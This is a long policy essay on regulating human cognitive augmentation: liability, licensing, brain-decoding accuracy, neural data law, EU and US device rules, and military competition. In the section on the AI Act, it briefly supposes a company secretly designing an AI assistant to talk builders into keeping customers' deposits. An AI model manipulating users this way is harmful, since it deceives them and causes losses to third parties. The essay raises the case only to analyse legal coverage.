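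Courts could treat compensation and punishment separately. A customer could claim against the builder without having to prove what went on in his brain, and the builder could then claim against the device's maker if the device was at fault. Erler and Müller want makers to be liable when a device malfunctions and the user clearly did nothing wrong. To punish the builder, a court would still need good evidence of what he intended.

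Changes in character are harder to deal with. *Closed-Loop Brain Devices in Offender Rehabilitation* describes a hypothetical man who obeyed the law until a brain intervention made him violent and pleasure-seeking. He then committed a rape. He meant to do it, so Mele's conditions don't excuse him, but he didn't choose to become someone who would do such a thing. If he had known of this risk and kept the device on because he enjoyed its effects, he would be much more to blame than if the crime had been his first symptom.

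*What will this do to me and my brain?* points out that when two people's brains are linked, neither may fully know their own part in a joint action. A court could hold them jointly liable, as it often does with business partners, but reduce one person's share if a log showed they played a smaller part. That would give both people a reason to keep a log.

### Licensing people for particular roles

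A licence can attach conditions to a job instead of to someone's whole life. Licences make most sense for jobs where a wide capability gap or a bad motive could do the most harm, such as judging, guardianship and building a superintelligence. An augmented judge might have to give reasons that an ordinary lawyer could follow, sit with an unaugmented colleague, and let an inspector see her implant's log once a year.

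This is the only measure here that could cover every type of augmentation, because its conditions depend on the role. But a woman whose parents selected her as an embryo would need a special licence because of something she never chose. A government could avoid this by setting the same conditions for everyone in the role, whether augmented or not.

The public would lose some good work. If a judge may rely only on reasons that others can follow, she will sometimes have to give up a correct decision because she can't explain it. An unlicensed person could also become the unofficial adviser of a licence holder who followed every recommendation.

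Regulators could license the adviser too, at least if it is an AI system. Erler and Müller suggest a certification process for AI advisers like those for human advisers, and report that Norway's financial sector has begun something similar. They would also require the system to justify its recommendations in detail. A certificate would cover only the version that inspectors had tested, so certification would also require control over updates.

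### Reading the brain to check intentions

A machine that could reliably read intentions would solve much of the problem of predictability. Current machines mostly decode words, and they work best when the person is trying to be understood. The usual measure of their accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of words a decoder gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words in the original sentence.

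Implants can decode attempted speech very well. *The 2026 PNPL Competition* (2026) notes that the best result is better than what human transcribers achieve on standard tests of recorded speech. Inner speech is closer to private thought. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) asked people with implants to say sentences silently to themselves, and decoded the sentences in real time.

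The best results without surgery need large scanners. In *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026) recorded nine people typing for ten hours each, using magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026) reports much worse results for decoding speech from such recordings, in research that mostly records people listening to stories.

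| What the person was doing | How researchers recorded the brain | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to speak | Implant | 2.5% |
| Silently saying set sentences, with a vocabulary of 125,000 words | Implant | 26% to 54% |
| Typing | MEG scanner | 39% on average |
| Mostly listening to speech | MEG scanner | 88% |
| Thinking freely | Implant | No intelligible sentences |

If each word had an independent chance of error, a ten-word sentence would contain no errors about 78% of the time at an error rate of 2.5%, and about 5% of the time at 26%. One missing "not" could make a builder's refusal to cheat read as a plan to cheat.

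Kunz and colleagues also looked for inner speech that participants had not been asked to produce. When one participant memorised sequences of three arrows, a decoder could identify the directions better than chance, apparently because she was repeating something like "up, right, up" to herself. The decoder could not do this when she memorised the shape of a line instead. When two other participants counted coloured shapes, it picked up rising numbers. But when people thought about something like a favourite film quotation, the output was mostly gibberish. So decoders can pick up some private thoughts, particularly those that people rehearse in words, but nobody has decoded a train of thought.

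Scanners are easy to avoid for now. Zhang and colleagues' system needs a room-sized MEG scanner and doesn't work in real time, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026). EEG, which uses electrodes on the scalp, is much more portable but less accurate. An earlier version of the system got 29% of characters wrong with MEG and 65% with EEG, according to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*.

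This protection may not last. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising as they collected more data, with each doubling bringing roughly the same gain. In *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, Jain (2026) found the same pattern in about 49 hours of recordings from one person, with no sign of levelling off. But both studies depended on people who sat still and followed instructions. Jain observes that nobody can record spontaneous inner speech and match it to the right words, and that researchers can't verify whether people think what they are told to think. An unwilling subject could think about something else.

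Even a perfect transcript of someone's thoughts would not be a record of their intentions. An honest builder may work out exactly what he would gain by keeping a deposit, then decide to finish the job, while another may steal on impulse without ever having thought about it before. Scientific American's *AI Decodes Visual Brain Activity—And Writes Captions for It* reports on a method that turns brain scans into descriptions of what a person is seeing or picturing, but people picture many things they will never do.

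Institutions may act on poor readings anyway. Some Chinese schools have tried EEG headbands that are supposed to measure pupils' attention. Erler and Müller report doubts about whether such devices measure it reliably, and note that even an accurate one might not show whether a pupil was concentrating on the lesson or on a phone. Gordon and Seth imagine someone losing access to credit because a device misread an intention to gamble.

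Kunz and colleagues tested two ways to keep inner speech private. They trained a decoder to treat it as silence, and they built a lock that opened only when the user silently said a keyword. The lock worked correctly 98.75% of the time. Regulators could require such protections in every speech implant, but a government that wanted to listen could order makers to leave them out.

### Two programs that can read each other

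People would arguably cooperate more if they could read one another's minds. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, imagines a game in which each player gives a shared computer a program to play for them, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses.

In the prisoner's dilemma from Proto and colleagues' experiment, both players earn 48 if they cooperate and 25 if they defect, while a lone defector earns 50 and leaves the other player with 12. If they meet only once, each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both get 25. But if each submits a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects, both cooperate and get 48. A player who submits any other program will face a defector and get at most 25, so neither can gain by switching, even though the game is played only once.

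This makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two programs that always defect are also stable, because neither player can do better by changing only their own program. Tennenholtz proved that programs can also sustain any feasible outcome in which each player gets at least what they could secure if the other tried to minimize their payoff, which here is 25. Some of these outcomes are very unequal. For example, a shared program could have the first player cooperate 40% of the time and the second player always cooperate. The first would average 0.4 × 48 + 0.6 × 50 = 49.2, and the second 0.4 × 48 + 0.6 × 12 = 26.4. The second player would accept this because any other program would get them at most 25. A very clever negotiator might well choose a program like this if they got to write it.

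Requiring identical programs is also fragile, since a single extra space in one program would cause both to defect. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used mathematical logic to avoid this problem. Their programs can cooperate with a different program if they can prove that it will cooperate in return.

Neither version works for brains. No two brains are identical, so a person who cooperated only with an exact copy of themselves would never cooperate with anybody. Nobody knows the rules of a brain well enough to prove what it will do. Gordon and Seth put the best current implants at around 1,000 electrodes, each detecting a few of the roughly 16 billion neurons in the cortex. At five neurons per electrode, an implant detects about one neuron in three million. Thinking also depends on chemical signals and on brain cells other than neurons.

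A person's intentions can also change after someone has read them. The shared computer runs the programs the players submitted, but a builder might sincerely intend on Monday to finish a job, then get a better offer on Tuesday and walk away. The result would apply to him only if someone stopped him from changing his mind, even when he had good reason to.

An emulation comes closer to Tennenholtz's players because its operators could copy it, compare it with another and run it unchanged. But it would keep to the inspected program only if it learned nothing new. AI agents that negotiate for people could use program equilibrium more easily, if their owners couldn't overrule them afterwards.

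People can get much of the same benefit from an ordinary contract. If a homeowner leaves her payment with a third party who releases it to the builder only when he finishes the roof, she doesn't have to know what he is thinking.

### The case for leaving minds alone

Mental privacy is a person's control over who may get information about their thoughts from their brain or nervous system. In 2017 the ethicists Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed it as a human right, along with cognitive liberty, mental integrity and psychological continuity. They saw cognitive liberty mainly as a right to refuse coercive uses of technology on one's mind. Mental integrity would protect people from harmful interference, such as the hacking of an implant, and psychological continuity would protect them from changes to their identity that they had not agreed to.

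The legal scholar Nita Farahany defines cognitive liberty more broadly, as self-determination over one's brain and mental experiences. In her view, it protects people who want to augment themselves as well as those who don't. The neuroscientist Rafael Yuste has campaigned for a similar set of "neurorights" that includes mental privacy and fair access to augmentation.

All of them would object to compulsory brain reading, and the prisoner's dilemma is not a good answer to their objection. In Tennenholtz's game each program can read the other, but real brain reading would mostly let employers read employees and governments read citizens. If a homeowner could read the lowest price her builder would accept, she would offer exactly that. People who knew someone was reading their thoughts might also stop considering ideas that looked bad at first, including the idea of reporting their employer.

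Another objection is that nobody requires unaugmented people to be predictable. A builder can change his trade, his religion or his politics without warning anyone, and he usually faces legal consequences only if he breaks a contract or hurts somebody. The inconsistent choices in Park and colleagues' money games also suggest that many ordinary people would fail a strict test of predictability.

This is a good argument against a general duty to be predictable, but a weaker one against special duties for people with special powers. Banks have to accept audits because their failure could ruin their customers, and lorry drivers have to meet stricter conditions than cyclists. By the same reasoning, someone with an implant that moves a cursor should have no extra duties, while anyone who controls a power grid should have several, whether or not they are augmented.

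Wang claims a right to be "purely human without mods". Protecting people from forced implants is fairly easy, though Erler and Müller worry about soldiers, who have to obey orders. They think civilian workers are more likely to be pressured to wear a headset than to have surgery.

Making sure that people can refuse augmentation without being penalized is much harder. If an augmented accountant does the same work in half the time, clients will prefer her, and a government could stop this only by limiting what she may do or earn. But it could forbid employers to require implants, and make sure that unaugmented people can still vote, rent a home, go to school and defend themselves in court without help from a machine. This would also preserve a pool of unaugmented people to serve as jurors, inspectors and comparison groups, without whom it would be hard to tell how much augmented people had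 changed.

### Regulating the device or the mind

Encryption, staged updates, logs and certificates for AI advisers regulate a device. Inspectors can usually check these measures without knowing what the user thinks, and can correct their own mistakes by changing a product. Disclosure and licensing regulate how a person deals with others. Checking someone's intentions, or adjusting an implant to keep their values steady, regulates the mind.

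This difference matters because a builder can obey a rule about his implant's software but can't reliably obey one about his thoughts. He can show officials the text of a contract they have misread, but if they misread his brain, he has little to offer except his word, which the machine was supposed to make unnecessary. A government that could punish intentions could also punish people for planning to vote against it.

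If a person tells an AI assistant everything, the chat history may reveal more than any current brain scanner, and a statute that protected only neural data would not cover it. Such a history needs protection as part of the person's mind, even though it is stored on a company's computer. Gordon and Seth suggest that the skull may also matter as a boundary, because no further boundary remains once a device has crossed it.

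An emulation would have no device separate from its mind to regulate. A log of its activity would record its thoughts, and an update could change who it was. Whoever controlled the computer could read and alter a person, so logging and updates, the mildest measures for an implant, would be among the most intrusive for an emulation.

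## What existing law covers and what it leaves out

Most laws that touch on augmentation were written to keep products safe, protect personal data or restrict what clinics do with embryos. Legislators didn't design them to help, for example, a homeowner who can no longer predict what her augmented builder will do. How much these laws help her depends on the kind of augmentation he has and where the two of them live.

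### Implants in the United States

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, according to its *Regulatory Overview for Neurological Devices*. An implant that stimulates the brain would normally be in class III, the highest-risk class. Its maker would have to give the FDA reasonable assurance that it was safe and effective before selling it. To test it on people first, the maker would need approval from an ethics board and an investigational device exemption, which is the FDA's permission to use an unapproved device in a trial.

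The FDA's guidance *Implanted Brain-Computer Interface (BCI) Devices for Patients with Paralysis or Amputation* (2021) covers only implants for the patients named in its title. It recommends laboratory tests and trial designs, and is not legally binding.

The law is less clear when the user is healthy. *Non-invasive brain stimulation and neuroenhancement* says that stimulators sold for wellness or cognitive enhancement don't count as medical devices in the US, as long as the seller doesn't explicitly link them to a disease. Bublitz, Chandler and colleagues (2025), in *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech*, think the FDA might have authority over implants because fitting them takes surgery, but note that the agency has set no specific rules.

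The wording of the statute suggests that the FDA has authority over memory implants. Its definition of a device includes products intended to affect the structure or any function of the body, whether or not the user is ill. Breast implants are a precedent, since many healthy women have them and the FDA still requires approval. The agency leaves low-risk wellness products alone, but its guidance excludes implants from that category and lists a neurostimulation product that claims to improve memory as an example of one that isn't low-risk. A company that sold a memory implant without approval would therefore be taking a large legal risk.

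The FDA's decision on the application is harder to predict. The agency weighs the probable benefit to health against the probable risk of injury, and it isn't obvious how much risk of bleeding in the brain a better memory would justify. The FDA would count impulsiveness caused by the implant as a harm to users, but if the implant made them slightly less likely to keep agreements, the agency might never find out, because makers don't have to measure that.

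The ethics board wouldn't fill this gap. Under federal rules, such boards are not supposed to consider the possible long-range effects of applying a trial's findings, such as effects on public policy. A board could consider whether a volunteer might become reckless during the trial, but not whether people without the implant could still manage their affairs once half the population had it.

### Brain stimulators in the European Union

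Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, private and public bodies in the member states, called notified bodies, assess riskier devices before they go on sale, and national authorities then police the market. The regulation mostly covers products with a medical purpose, but its Annex XVI adds some without one, including coloured contact lenses, liposuction equipment and certain brain stimulators. *From speculation to regulation* (Rethwilm, Litschel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the EU wanted to stop companies from avoiding the device rules by selling much the same machine for exercise, well-being or cognitive enhancement.

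The stimulators in Annex XVI send electric currents or magnetic fields through the skull to change the activity of neurons. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/2347* (2022) moved them from class I, the lowest, to class III, on the grounds that the changes could last a long time and be hard to reverse. Makers of class III devices have to run clinical investigations, with very few exceptions. Equivalent stimulators with a medical purpose stay in class IIa or IIb.

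A companion measure, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/2346* (2022), requires makers to analyse psychological risks, long-term changes in how the brain functions, and the possibility that stimulating one region weakens another. The device must have an emergency stop, switch itself off when it reaches its maximum output, and keep out unauthorised users, for instance with a key or a code. The instructions must rule out use by groups including children, pregnant women and people with epilepsy, unless the maker has specific evidence that the device is safe for them.

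The same regulation very strictly limits the remaining risk. A patient may accept some danger in exchange for treatment, but an enhancement device has no medical benefit to outweigh its dangers. Any side effects must therefore be temporary and must not need treatment to prevent death or permanent damage. Rethwilm and colleagues object that this ignores probability. Under a literal reading, a device that permanently harmed one user in ten million would fail, while one that gave every user a headache might pass. Makers may argue for an exception, but it is hard to tell from the rules which arguments will succeed.

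Yet the regulation leaves out brain implants. The sixth recital in its preamble states that it should not cover invasive stimulators, such as electrodes placed partly or wholly inside the body. MDCG (2023), the official guidance on Annex XVI, confirms that the MDR covers a listed non-medical product only if the companion measure does too. An implant that stimulates the brain to improve memory is therefore outside the device rules if its maker claims no medical purpose, even though a headband that sends a weak current through the scalp to improve memory is in the EU's highest risk class.

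*Cybersecurity of brain–computer interfaces*, a German legal analysis, finds the same gap, using Neuralink as its example. It suggests that legislators were thinking only of stimulation through the skull. Bublitz and colleagues say the EU deferred regulating implants. Either way, general product safety law still requires an implant to be safe, but no notified body has to check it before the first sale.

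The rules for headbands have been in dispute ever since. The European Ombudsman's *Proposal for a solution on the decision of the European Commission*, from November 2023, criticised the Commission for relying on sources, mostly from 2013 and 2014, that six member states had sent it, without checking whether newer research disagreed. Rethwilm and colleagues traced the regulation's list of 12 side effects to two closely related papers on ethics and policy. The states' sources mentioned only five of the 12 in connection with the kind of device the regulation covers. Fatigue and irritability, for example, came from passages about neurofeedback, a form of training that sends no current into the brain.

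The European Ombudsman's *Commission agrees to Ombudsman proposal to verify evidence* (2024) reports that the Commission agreed in 2024 to ask its scientific committee to re-examine the evidence. The committee evaluated 907 sources. In its preliminary opinion, summarised in the European Office of Cyprus' *Public consultation*, the committee found strong evidence that stimulation through the skull is safe under professional supervision but little information about non-medical use. Public comment closed in February 2026, and Rethwilm and colleagues still called the opinion preliminary in August. The class III rule remains in force, though Medtech Insight's *Manufacturers Of Annex XVI Non-Clinical Devices Get Extra Time* reports that the Commission has extended the transition periods for products already on sale.

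The Commission acted on a plausible worry before it had good evidence. Rethwilm and colleagues describe an ethics committee that then suspended all its decisions on brain stimulation research, including research on medical uses. A regulator that listed "becoming unpredictable" as a side effect based on thought experiments could expect similar trouble.

### Neural data

Chile was the first country to protect brain data. A constitutional amendment of October 2021 requires the law to protect brain activity and the data that come from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for the change, then bought a headset that reads brain signals through the scalp. Its American maker, Emotiv, stored his recordings on its servers, and he couldn't export them without a paid licence.

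In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete the brain data its headset had collected from Girardi. The court held that using the data for research required his specific consent, and it told the public health institute and the customs service to examine the headset. Bublitz and colleagues know of no country with special rules for non-medical devices that only read the brain. The Chilean ruling is a partial exception because it required an official review of such a device, but it dealt with a single product.

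Several American states have added neural data to their privacy laws.

| State | What the law requires | Who must comply | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, since August 2024 | Consent before using neural data that serve to identify someone | Organisations under the state's privacy act | Attorney general and district attorneys |
| California, since January 2025 | Letting people limit the use of their neural data | Larger businesses and data traders | Attorney general and the state privacy agency |
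| Montana, since October 2025 | Express consent, with separate consent for some kinds of sharing | Companies that collect genetic or neural data from consumers | Attorney general |
| Connecticut, since July 2026 | Consent before using data from the central nervous system | Organisations under the state's privacy act | Attorney general |

Because the state laws are worded differently, they leave out different things. A company that used a headset only to guess its customers' moods, without identifying anybody, could argue that Colorado's rule didn't apply. Connecticut protects signals from the brain and spinal cord but not those from nerves in the arm, which a wristband can pick up. California's definition of neural data excludes anything a company infers from non-neural information, such as someone's typing speed or chat history.

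The US has no federal equivalent. The MIND Act, which Senators Schumer, Cantwell and Markey introduced in September 2025, would direct the Federal Trade Commission to study neural data and recommend rules, but it would put no immediate duties on headset companies. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, it lapses. The EU has no separate neural data law either, but its General Data Protection Regulation covers all personal data and sets stricter conditions for health information, which would probably include most of what an implant records. National data protection authorities enforce the regulation.

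All these laws protect the person whose brain produces the data, as advocates of mental privacy want. They don't help others predict that person's behavior, and they make it harder to do so by reading the person's brain.

### International standards and China

The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted a recommendation on responsible innovation in neurotechnology in December 2019. In it, the OECD asks governments and companies to put safety first, protect brain data, include people who might otherwise miss out, and watch for misuse. The recommendation mentions human enhancement as one of the questions the technology raises, but it focuses on health and sets no conditions for enhancement. Nobody can enforce it, although member governments have said they intend to follow it.

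UNESCO's member states adopted a broader recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It advises against non-therapeutic use in children and young people, whose brains are still developing, and warns employers against using the technology to monitor productivity. The advice on children would count against Alexandr Wang's plan to give his future children implants, but the recommendation leaves healthy adults free to enhance themselves. It doesn't bind governments, though they have to report on the steps they have taken to follow it.

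China's ethics guidelines for BCI research, from February 2024, deal with enhancement more directly. They prioritize restoring lost functions but allow research on enhancing healthy people, for example by adjusting attention, sleep or memory, to a moderate extent if it is strictly regulated and the benefit is clear. Under the guidelines, researchers should not let a BCI replace or weaken human decision-making. The guidelines come from a committee under the science ministry, and researchers' own institutions are mainly responsible for applying them.

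A slightly older Chinese measure has more force and comes closer to the concern about predictability. Since December 2023, China's ethics review rules have required outside experts to conduct a second review of certain sensitive projects, including those developing systems that merge humans and machines and strongly influence people's behaviour or emotions. A laboratory developing an implant that let an AI model steer its user's decisions would presumably need that review. The rule applies only to research and development, so it wouldn't cover use of the implant after that stage.

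More recent Chinese policy is mainly about growth. In July 2025 seven government departments published a plan for the BCI industry, with targets of technical breakthroughs by 2027 and internationally competitive companies by 2030. The plan promotes some consumer uses as well as medical ones, but sets no limit on how much enhancement is allowed.

### Selecting and editing embryos

Parents in the United States can legally choose an embryo for its predicted intelligence. Federal rules cover the general quality of laboratories, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading advertisements, but no federal agency has to approve a polygenic score before a company sells it. Professional bodies can only advise clinics against using such scores.

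Since 2015 Congress has repeatedly attached a condition to the FDA's budget that stops the agency from considering any trial in which doctors would create a pregnancy from an embryo with heritable genetic edits. Such a trial needs the FDA's permission, so it can't lawfully begin. The ban lasts only as long as Congress keeps renewing that condition.

In the United Kingdom, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) licenses clinics and lets them test embryos only for specified reasons, mainly to avoid serious inherited illness. Choosing for intelligence isn't one of them. Implanting an embryo with edited genes is a crime. But patients have a legal right to their own data, and in December 2025 The Guardian reported that some British couples had sent their embryos' genetic data to an American company for scoring. The HFEA objects to clinics acting on the results, though it would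 be hard to prove why a couple chose one healthy embryo over another.

Germany's stricter Embryo Protection Act makes it a crime to test embryos before implantation unless there is a high risk of serious hereditary disease, miscarriage or stillbirth, and an ethics commission must approve each case. Altering the human germline is punishable by up to five years in prison. German couples can still travel to the United States for embryo selection.

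The British and German restrictions would help somewhat with predictability, because they limit how different the next generation can become. But their main purpose is to protect embryos and restrict selection to medical reasons, and they put no conditions on a child who was selected as an embryo in New York and grows up in Munich.

### AI assistants

The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating a merger without surgery. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies when the system seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It binds companies that supply such systems and organisations that use them. National authorities enforce it, with fines of up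 to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An explanatory note to the Act gives machine-brain interfaces as an example of what could make such manipulation easier.

The ban on manipulation covers harm to other people as well as to the user. If a company secretly designed an assistant to talk builders into keeping their customers' deposits, the customers' losses would count. But the ban wouldn't cover most of an assistant's influence. An update that made a million users quicker to sue probably wouldn't count as manipulation if the assistant gave its reasons openly.

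Since August 2026 the Act has also required companies to design chatbots and similar systems so that people know when they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious. A homeowner who gets a message from her builder's AI agent should therefore learn that an AI wrote it. If the builder reads the agent's advice and repeats it to her in person, nobody has to tell her that it came from an AI. The duty applies only when an AI communicates with people directly, so it would not cover a person merged with an AI who passes on what the AI produces.

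### A healthy adult asks for a memory implant

Suppose the builder, who is healthy, wants an implant that stimulates his brain to help him store and recall memories. It sends his brain signals through his phone to an AI model, which decides when to stimulate. The model also advises him on prices and contracts. No company sells such a product, so this example applies the rules to something their drafters never saw.

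In the United States he would probably have to wait for a clinical trial. The FDA would treat the implant as a device that affects a function of the body, and the part of the software that controls the stimulation would need approval too. The maker would also have to show how it planned to find and fix security flaws.

If the FDA had already approved the implant for patients with memory loss, the builder might look for a surgeon willing to give it to him too. Federal law leaves doctors free to use an approved device on a patient "for any condition or disease", even one the FDA never considered. But the builder has no condition or disease, so it is doubtful whether this protection covers his surgeon. The surgeon could also face discipline from a state medical board or a malpractice suit.

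In the EU, the regulation of an implant would depend on the purpose its maker wrote on the label. An implant for treating memory loss would be a class III medical device, and a notified body would have to certify it. The same implant labelled "for healthy adults who want to remember more" would fall into the gap that the sixth recital leaves. The builder would still need a surgeon willing to put it in his head, and national medical law might forbid the operation, but no device regulator would have to approve the implant.

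The gap also affects the AI model. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, the EU's Council and Parliament agreed in May 2026 to keep medical devices fully within the AI Act. AI that forms a safety-related part of such a device counts as high-risk if a notified body has to assess the device. High-risk status brings duties on testing, record-keeping and human oversight. With no notified body involved, the software in the memory implant wouldn't become high-risk by this route, but the same software in a headband would.

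| Step | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the implant on healthy volunteers | FDA permission and an ethics board | National research law, usually with an ethics committee |
| Selling it for enhancement | FDA approval, very probably | No device approval; general product safety law applies |
| Fitting it | A licensed surgeon, with the patient's informed consent | The same, under national law |
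| Letting AI control the stimulation | Part of the device's approval | No device approval |
| Letting the same AI advise on contracts | No approval | No approval, but the ban on manipulation applies |
| Updating the stimulation software | FDA approval for significant changes, unless it has agreed a plan for them in advance | No approval |
| Updating the advice | No approval | No approval |
| Collecting his brain data | Depends on the state | A legal ground under data protection law, probably his explicit consent |
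| Telling his customers | Not required | Not required |

The two systems differ most in how they treat the hardware. They treat the advice almost identically, though it may matter more to his customers. In the United States, the maker might have to send the FDA evidence before increasing the current by a tenth, but it could immediately change the model so that he negotiated much more aggressively, without telling anyone.

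### Which concerns the law addresses

The table sets the instruments against four concerns. "Indirectly" means that a rule with some other purpose might help.

| Instrument | Safety of the user | Privacy | Fair access | Others' ability to predict the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device rules | Yes | Little, apart from device security | No | Indirectly, if a change in conduct counts as a side effect |
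| EU device rules | Yes for stimulation through the skull, no for enhancement implants | Little | No | Indirectly, through the analysis of psychological risks |
| Chile's constitution and the Emotiv ruling | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| American state laws on neural data | No | Yes | No | No |
| MIND Act (proposal) | For study only | For study only | No | No |
| OECD recommendation | Yes, not binding | Yes, not binding | Yes, not binding | Indirectly, through watching for misuse |
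| UNESCO recommendation | Yes, not binding | Yes, not binding | Yes, not binding | No specific duty |
| Chinese ethics rules | Yes | Yes | In general terms | Partly, through expert review of systems that strongly influence behaviour |
| British and German embryo laws | Partly | Partly | No | Indirectly, by limiting how far children can differ |
| EU AI Act | Partly | Partly | No | Partly, through the ban on manipulation and the duty to reveal an AI |

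The last column is nearly empty. China's expert review and the EU's AI Act both deal with technology that changes what people do, but neither addresses whether a neighbour, customer or colleague can still predict someone's behaviour. No instrument in the table would require a company to test this before and after an augmentation.

The fair access column is hardly better. Its only firm wording comes from documents that nobody can enforce, so none of these rules would stop the rich from getting an enhancement first.

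Ordinary law makes the gap less alarming than it looks in the table. If the builder keeps the deposit and abandons the job, the homeowner can sue him whether or not he is augmented. Fraud is still illegal if an AI suggested it, and licensing boards can discipline an augmented surgeon as they would any other. Because these laws apply to everybody, nobody has to decide who counts as augmented. But they mostly act after someone has suffered a loss, and they depend on the victim being able to tell what happened. A homeowner who signs a contract with a trap she will never understand may not realise that she has a claim.

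The Mental Impact Assessment that Bublitz and colleagues propose for every non-medical implant is the proposal that comes closest to filling the last column. Before a company could sell an implant, researchers would have to look for subtle changes in users' experience, thinking and patterns of behaviour under realistic conditions, including effects that appear only when users interact with other people. Bublitz and colleagues want a moratorium on sales until such an assessment exists, and a ban on these implants for children.

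Bublitz and colleagues designed the assessment to protect users, but regulators could cheaply add a test of how well users' coworkers and customers can predict their behavior. Winning support for the moratorium would be harder. Bublitz and colleagues see no pressing social need for these implants, but people who hope enhanced researchers will solve AI alignment would disagree. The group also admits that some earlier moratoria have failed and that a workable assessment may take years to develop.

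## Whether rules would survive rivalry between states and companies

A government will find it hard to keep a moratorium on enhancement, like the one Bublitz and colleagues want, if it thinks its rivals are enhancing their people. It may fear losing a war, or just its best companies. If every government reasons this way, they could all drop rules that each of them would rather have kept.

### Whether a country that waits would be overtaken

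How much a state or company loses by waiting depends on how quickly an enhancement takes effect and how soon it could notice and copy a rival's use of it. Embryo selection takes effect very slowly, because the children need more than twenty years to grow up. Suppose a country uses it for a tenth of all births, and it adds 7 IQ points, as sellers' figures imply for parents with ten embryos. The average in that generation would rise by only 0.7 points, though the number of people above 145 would rise by about a third if scores kept their usual spread. A rival that took five years to notice and follow would have selected children five years younger, a small handicap in such a slow competition.

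The programme would also be easy to notice. IVF accounts for under 3% of American births, so a country like the United States would have to more than triple its fertility clinics to raise that share to a tenth.

Adults could use an implant or an AI assistant straight away, so a rival would have less time to respond. Waiting would hurt a rival most if the first enhanced engineers used their lead to design even better enhancements. But a country that waits can copy what worked and avoid what injured people.

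### What armed forces have published

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human Augmentation* (2021), a study written with German defence planners, warns that countries may have to use augmentation or lose influence, prosperity and security to those that do. It says ethicists and the public should have a voice but shouldn't decide the matter. It warns of an arms race unless governments start talking early. The study isn't official policy in either country. In a blog post about it, UK Strategic Command (2021) compares augmentation to cyber warfare and suggests that falling behind in augmentation could be even more dangerous.

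The study makes much more cautious claims about what armies can do now. It rates genetics and brain interfaces as immature, and predicts large gains at low cost from better sleep, nutrition and monitoring. It also notes that an augmentation might make a commander more intelligent but a worse leader, or more likely to make unethical decisions. An army that hurried to keep up could therefore weaken itself.

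France's Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the Augmented Soldier* (2020) likewise opposes holding back research, because French forces could fall behind. But it would ban several uses, including genetic enhancement, cognitive augmentation that affects a soldier's free will when firing, and anything that could lead soldiers to overstep military discipline. It asks the armed forces always to seek reversible methods and to study side effects before using any augmentation. Soldiers would normally have to consent, though the armed forces could define exceptions.

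These limits apply only to augmentations that cross what the committee calls the body barrier, such as implants and drugs. They would not cover an AI system that told a soldier through a headset when to fire. The committee recognises that such equipment might alter a soldier's judgement, but leaves the problem for later work.

In 2024 NATO's defence ministers adopted what the alliance calls the first international strategy on biotechnology and human enhancement (NATO, 2024). Its six principles include explicit and informed consent, for which it mentions no exceptions, and preserving people's judgement and freedom of conscience. The French committee rules out genetic enhancement, but NATO says only that members should consider whether a change is reversible, invasive or heritable, and that none of these criteria draws a clear line. The British and German planners had expected such differences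 to make it harder for allies to fight together.

Armies have good reason to want predictable soldiers, since a commander has to know that troops will follow orders and hold their fire. But they don't want the enemy to predict what their soldiers will do, and the French committee lists taking an opponent by surprise among the benefits of augmentation. So even an army that followed all its own rules might do nothing to reassure neighboring countries.

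### Declared aims and demonstrated ability

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has declared one of the most ambitious aims for cognitive augmentation. In 2019 it funded six teams to develop wearable devices that would let healthy troops exchange signals with machines. DARPA's *Six Paths to the Nonsurgical Future of Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2019) lists controlling drone swarms and defending computer networks as possible uses.

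DARPA aimed to build a device that could read from and write to 16 channels in 16 cubic millimetres of brain tissue within 50 milliseconds, according to its page *Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology*. That is one channel per cubic millimetre, a volume that holds tens of thousands of neurons in human cortex, so even a device that met the target would have been far from reading a soldier's thoughts. The page now marks the programme as complete and reports no results.

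One team, led by the research organisation Battelle, planned to inject tiny magnetic particles and guide them to the right part of the brain with a magnet. It reached the second of three phases and said its data suggested it could get the particles into the brain without surgery. Human trials might follow if DARPA chose the team for the third phase.

China's declared aims are mostly industrial. The plan from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (2025) and six other bodies aims to create two or three globally influential BCI companies and to get factories to use the technology. The government has also made approval fast. Dhawan explains in *China's First Commercial Brain Implant Shows Why Neurotechnology Needs Governance* (2026) that China approved innovative medical devices in an average of 180 days in 2024, while the equivalent American route would take just over 300 days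 at best. A device qualifies for the Chinese route only if its main working principle is new to China, so the route rewards companies for being first.

The approved implant, NEO, has only eight sensors, but Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026) mentions a newer system with 1,000 channels that the Beijing company BCIFlex unveiled in March. More channels don't improve intelligence, though, and no Chinese or American implant has yet made anyone cleverer.

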